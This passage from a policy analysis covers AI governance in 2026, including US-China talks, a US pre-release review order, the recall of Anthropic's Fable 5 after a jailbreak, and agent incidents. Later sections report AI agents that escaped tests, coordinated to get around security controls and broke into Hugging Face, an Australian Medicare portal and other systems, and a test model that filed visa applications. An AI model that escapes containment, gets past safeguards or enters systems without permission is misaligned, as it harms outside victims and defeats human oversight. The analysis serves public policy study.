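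European rules have also delayed products. Google kept Bard out of the EU until July 2023, almost four months after its first launch, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. But nothing suggests that Google developed its models more slowly as a result.

Europe lags badly in building models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The AI Act cannot explain much of that gap, because its first duties applied only in February 2025, although companies may have been cautious in anticipation. Britain has no AI act, yet it attracted only $4.5 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States. Access to capital, chips and a large home market probably matters much more than the rules written so far.

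China's launch rules delayed its first chatbots, and Baidu waited more than five months to open Ernie Bot to everyone. Yet DeepSeek built R1 in China, which requires approval for public chatbots, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leading American companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that American bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company and that money never had been.

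China's record shows that a country can check chatbots before launch and still compete. It is much weaker evidence about stricter rules, because China's checks apply only to services offered to the public. Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the rules, and every comparison here has the same problem. The rivalry argument is most plausible for a long pause or a strict licence for training frontier models, but no country has tried either.

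Rivalry with China also explains less of the hurry than companies suggest. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that companies often say China leaves them no choice, but that the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. Microsoft rushed Bing and OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o to compete with Google. There are exceptions, such as Altman's announcement after R1 appeared that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

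American officials' own account of the race suggests there is time for some caution. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, and the United States can restrict chip exports whatever rules it sets for companies at home. If he is right, a few more weeks of testing should not end the American lead. But Chinese commentators think the export restrictions will make their industry self-sufficient sooner, according to Asia Times, so that lead may not last.

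### Talks between the United States and China

A country has less reason to fear regulating AI if its rival agrees to do the same. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but official talks then stopped for two years. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

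Both sides had reasons for suspicion. Thorbecke notes that an account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. In September 2026, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public while officials in Washington discussed them in private.

After a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September that they would hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

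If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call over the channel between the two governments could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each must tell the other. An expert quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

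Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work.

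Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from safety talks without trusting China or slowing down, and the fact that the talks still went ahead supports this. Agreements of this kind lower the risk of an accident or a misunderstanding, but they do little to reduce the pressure to release models quickly, because neither country has promised to test its models longer or hold any back.

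### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get further with a larger group. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
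- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to introduce safeguards before the 2027 summit, because the technology is moving so fast.

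The second and third aims would put a country at little disadvantage in any race. California already requires incident reports, Illinois will require audits, and the EU has rules on both. The first aim is harder to make a requirement, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a very capable model. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, so they might well accept another statement of principle. A binding rule would also need a way for each country to check that the others were following it, and Britain has not yet proposed how to do this.

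Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. China has reasons to consider it, since its AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump's position in Shenzhen makes American support less likely. Because Burnham has put international principles first, the timing of Britain's own AI law also depends partly on governments that are reluctant to agree to any such principles.

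## How the US government came to review models before release in 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year removing AI rules. In June 2026, without any new law from Congress, it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the public was already using and approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. The change followed a jump, announced by Anthropic in April, in AI models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

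### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so making a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

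Such a model helps attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start through its Project Glasswing programme. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and that checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. OpenAI took a similar approach a week after Anthropic, offering its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted security professionals, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

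Anthropic chose its own partners at first, but when it proposed in late April to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of around 120, the White House opposed the plan. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new companies without slowing the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

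The worry about security had some basis, because Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had accessed Mythos Preview without permission. But the government and Anthropic were also already in a dispute. In February, Trump had told the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it without conditions and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was fighting these measures in court.

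The expansion went ahead on 2 June and was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said it had first spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Some of the people Nextgov spoke to for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump signed the order on 2 June. The final version reportedly cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30 and otherwise changed little.

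The order, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and decide what result makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
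3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although many reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model before the public does. For example, it would allow a company that finishes a covered model on 1 September to share it with the government until 1 October, then with partners until 1 November, and only then release it to the public.

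The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify, although President Biden's 2023 order covered both dangers. The new order also does not specify what should happen if officials conclude that a covered model is too dangerous to release.

The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump could hardly have created one through the order anyway. Just Security points out that a president needs an existing or new statute to impose licensing, and that the order invoked none. But the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, not their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

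### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with what the company considered its strongest safeguards so far. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block a lot of harmless work as well, so that a user who got past them would usually still be far from anything dangerous.

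The US government had seen Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

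On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called senior officials after its researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, so it was an unlikely company to cause the withdrawal of Anthropic's best product.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report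 carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic calls this a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a particular behaviour, as opposed to a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code.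 Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that officials would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That criticism is about Anthropic's response, and could be fair even if the flaw was small. Anthropic has an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but other companies can check its claim about what their own models do. The letter did not explain the danger, so outsiders can examine only one side's evidence.

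### Export law as a way to recall a model

Export law normally requires a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technical information abroad. It also covers some transfers within the United States, called "deemed exports". For example, if an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's own country. The Commerce Department can immediately require a single company to get a licence, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department has done this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

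The department had never used these powers on an AI model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner.

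The harder legal problem is whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay where they are. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the technology is not transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department does not already have it.

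The department's best reply may be that foreign rivals could use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, the version that people write and read, yet the rule on deemed exports covers source code but not finished programs. If the chance of reconstruction does not make a finished program controlled technology, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology. Lawfare, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, was more favorable to the government and called the likely legal framework at least "facially plausible".

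Export law was also poorly suited to this purpose. The R Street Institute points out that people can sign up for an AI service without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. An American could have passed Fable's answers to anyone abroad without breaking the directive. The restriction was therefore easy to evade unless the service was shut down for everyone, which is what happened.

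On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, who had tested them, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the process for consulting other agencies and the public set out in the law on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

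Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little time to rule.

### How Fable came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reported. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other companies could not tell from this how to avoid the same treatment.

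Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department recalled a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

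Anthropic also made new promises to the government. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power to help them run tests. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. No statute requires this, but Anthropic announced the promises on the day the government lifted the controls, so they do not seem entirely voluntary.

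The quarrel exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How much more can someone do with the jailbreak than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

On 12 June, Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about the first question. Anyone can investigate it by giving the same task to other models, which would have taken far less time than an 18-day shutdown.

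### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

When OpenAI was about to release its own new model, the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave around 20 companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo described by The Decoder.

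OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed because this seemed the best way to reach everyone within weeks. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, and OpenAI released it to the public that month.

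Officials seem to have had a threshold in mind. After the Fable shutdown, one told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own systems first. Sol, the most capable of the three versions of GPT-5.6, met that description, since OpenAI reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking. The threshold doesn't explain as well why the limit also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI put Terra's general performance close to GPT-5.5's, which was already public, although it also reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions.

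### A framework the public cannot read

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

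On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the framework for regulating AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that only the companies that attended would learn the details. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together, with no single agency in charge.

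*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open-weight models, at least for now. This leaves out the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The exemption may be there because open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones, and because many of the strongest come from China, where developers have little reason to volunteer for an American security review. Reviewing only American open-weight models could put their developers at a disadvantage. But the exemption will become harder to defend as open-weight models reach the level that alarmed officials in April. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

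Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to get the result they wanted. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because attackers would gain nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or whether a company can appeal.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies had read it while most open-source developers had not. A small developer that hopes to build a closed frontier model has the same problem, because it cannot plan for rules it has never seen. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed things outsiders did not know, including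 which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Releases since August

Companies have kept releasing their most capable models in stages. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Britain's AISI among the outside testers, and says it examined the model's alignment and how easily people could monitor it. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and other models with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. Members of Project Glasswing moved to one of these levels.

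The US government's role in these releases, and in that of Google's Gemini 4, is unclear. The order does not require companies or agencies to announce reviews, so a model that launches without any mention of one may still have been reviewed. Without such announcements, outsiders also cannot judge whether the framework catches dangerous models, delays harmless ones or does very little.

### Licensing without a law

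The case for some kind of check is strong. An attacker with a model like Mythos could harm hospitals, banks and power companies that had never bought anything from Anthropic. The government also knows things a developer does not, such as which of its own systems are weakest and what foreign intelligence services are trying to do. If officials see a model before its release, they can use the time to repair those systems. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* made this case, describing the order as a partnership with industry and contrasting it with Biden's "top-down" approach.

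Some of the administration's critics agree that the government needs such a power. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for compulsory tests, run by qualified third parties, for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

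Critics object mainly to how the government acquired the power. The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the Fable shutdown and the GPT-5.6 request together amount to licensing, although no single step does. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review, and sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this. From the opposite side of the political spectrum, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the system as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

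"De facto licensing" seems an accurate description of the government's review of GPT-5.6, at least. OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had threatened a competitor with prosecution, and it waited for permission before the public launch. The company describes its cooperation as voluntary, and nobody knows what officials would have done if it had refused.

An ordinary licensing system would give companies more protection, because it would have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Even China's filing process is clearer in some respects, because a company can look up the tests its chatbot must pass, while an American developer that was not at the August meeting has nothing similar to consult.

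Unpublished rules also make favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or holding up a company whose rival the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, and the actual evidence of favouritism is mixed. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February and treated it most harshly, but two weeks later it also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute. The harsher treatment could reflect a grudge, or the fact that Anthropic's Fable was already public and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not. In its fact sheet the White House denied being in the business of "picking winners and losers", a claim others could check if the criteria were published.

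Allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Some of their governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, Just Security reports. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The week before his government made Anthropic cut off US allies, Trump had signed a memorandum meant to ensure that no company could switch off an AI system on which American forces depend. The government eased the controls on 26 June. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were in the United States, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners at the end of the month. Episodes like this give other countries a reason to buy from other suppliers or build their own models, which works against the administration's aim of having its allies use American AI.

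A review at release also comes too late to influence how a company builds a model. By then the company has finished most of the training, and its staff may have used the model for months. Under the order, a developer can approach the government earlier, but only to find out whether the model will qualify. The June directive affected Anthropic's internal use only because some of its employees were foreign.

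### Holding back and pulling back

The four models that the government dealt with between April and July reached their users in different ways:

| Model | Who limited access | Who could use it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, from the start | About 50 organisations at first, about 200 from June | No general release planned |
| Fable 5 | The Commerce Department, three days after public release | Nobody | 12 June to 1 July |
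| Mythos 5 | Anthropic from the start, then the Commerce Department | Selected partners; nobody from 12 June; approved US organisations from 26 June | Still limited after 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies | From 26 June until the public launch in July |

Holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders time to find thousands of flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. But less than 12 weeks later, OpenAI announced a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test.

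Withholding a model also draws attention to it. Anthropic had said publicly that its model could threaten national security, so officials were likely to react strongly when another company reported a way around the safeguards on that model's successor. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the shutdown. That is unfair if the danger was real, and the flaws that Glasswing's partners found suggest that it was. Still, a company that quietly released a similar model might have attracted less scrutiny, which gives developers less reason to be open about what they find.

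Delay before release did much less damage than withdrawal afterwards. Within hours, Fable's customers lost a product that some had already built into their work, while GPT-5.6's customers waited a little longer for something they had never used. This favours reviewing models before release, but early access alone would not have prevented the Fable shutdown. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and knew the release date, and Anthropic had warned publicly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Nobody had settled how serious a jailbreak would have to be to stop a release, so officials and Anthropic argued about it on a Friday afternoon, when the model was already in public use.

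## How oversight is moving from release to development inside companies

A review before release does not cover the months in which a company trains and tests a model and its staff start using it. Much of this testing and internal use now involves agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools and sometimes the internet. An agent with internet access can break into other people's computers even if its developer has not released it.

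Most existing rules apply late or weakly to AI development inside companies. China's apply only once a company offers a service to the public, the EU's exempt some research, and the US order of June 2026 is voluntary. California's come closest to covering internal use. Large developers must send the state their assessments of the risks of internal use, but the state cannot stop that use even if an assessment is alarming.

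Rules tied to release can make internal use more attractive. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers still speeds up its research, avoids most of the duties those rules impose, and can sell the public a weaker model.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), says that hundreds of agents coordinated and got around security controls. The European Commission responded by sending OpenAI formal questions. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to a bill he was already sponsoring.

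In another incident, in June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The delay of at least two months seems to have damaged trust more than the breach itself did. A government that hears about a break-in the same week can check what the intruder saw, warn the people affected and fix the vulnerability. American reporting laws would probably not have helped, because California's definition of a critical incident excludes most break-ins that injure nobody, and the state's emergency office has no duty to a health agency in Canberra.

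By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission, and notes that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

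We cannot use these numbers to rank the companies, because OpenAI's 19 cases cover many kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic's four are all unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. A company that watches its agents closely and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither. The cases do show that models can harm outsiders before release. In their Carnegie report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say such risks were previously hypothetical but are now documented, and they expect the incidents to become more frequent as models improve.

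They also changed what campaigners asked for. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition complains that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asks for compulsory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

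### The White House accord

The administration first responded with another set of promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made pledges to President Biden in 2023, did not sign.

The accord has four layers of control. It originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

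| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what a model can do and how well it behaves, during training as well as in use; keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal | In place by 31 December 2026 |
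| External auditor or evaluator | Judge independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is roughly how large companies check their accounts. Staff follow procedures, internal auditors check the staff, outside auditors check both, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. But financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting rules that the company did not write, while the accord leaves the signatories to work out safety standards among themselves. The signatories also have to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish their own minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in January may have few standards to audit against.

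Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, and the accord creates no legal duties, though its text says governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Voluntary promises have a mixed record, since the average signatory of the 2023 pledges could show that it had kept about half of them. The accord improves on those pledges by explicitly covering training and by making named people inside each company responsible for checking whether the controls work. If the companies keep to the accord's schedule, they will also have outside auditors a year before Illinois begins to require audits in 2028.

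### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, and it has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the force's leaders have divided the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on the risks, with a part on how to control models and hold their developers accountable. New laws and rules did not come up at the first meeting, according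 to a White House account.

The first case to reach the task force concerned a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications. That week the task force's leaders told all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

No statute backs this warning. Companies may take it seriously anyway, because in June the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's newest models offline within hours, and several AI companies want federal contracts. But the warning is weakened because nobody outside government knows what counts as late. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while the task force has not yet published a deadline. A cautious company might report everything, and a less cautious one could argue afterwards that it didn't know a case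 was serious enough to report.

A reporting system run by a defence official may also suit some incidents better than others. The Pentagon is well placed to act on a warning that a foreign government is attacking a laboratory, but it is a less obvious place to report that an AI agent has exposed hospital patients' records. The task force has not promised that victims, at home or abroad, will be told.

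### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties were unhappy with this way of working well before the accord. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were already calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc" in early August. Congress's own progress was slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

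The most prominent bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed from their June draft and introduced on 23 July with two more members of each party. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check the largest developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. If each day of delay counted, publishing a safety report 22 days late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could cost a developer up to $22 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

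Americans for Responsible Innovation objected mainly that the July version would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk immediately and permanently, although the market for verifiers would take years to build, and that it left developers to decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals as well. Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revised version so far.

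Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (news release, Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares these two bills with a third. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

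| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a House Republican | A Senate Democrat | A House Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must pass | Safety standards set by the government | An approval process, much like a licence | No binding federal standards |
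| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | No release without approval | The government can block dangerous models |
| Internal use | Tests before internal deployment; possible limits on the pace of research | Approval depends on release | The July version required reports on catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Stronger state laws | Still apply | Still apply | Still apply |

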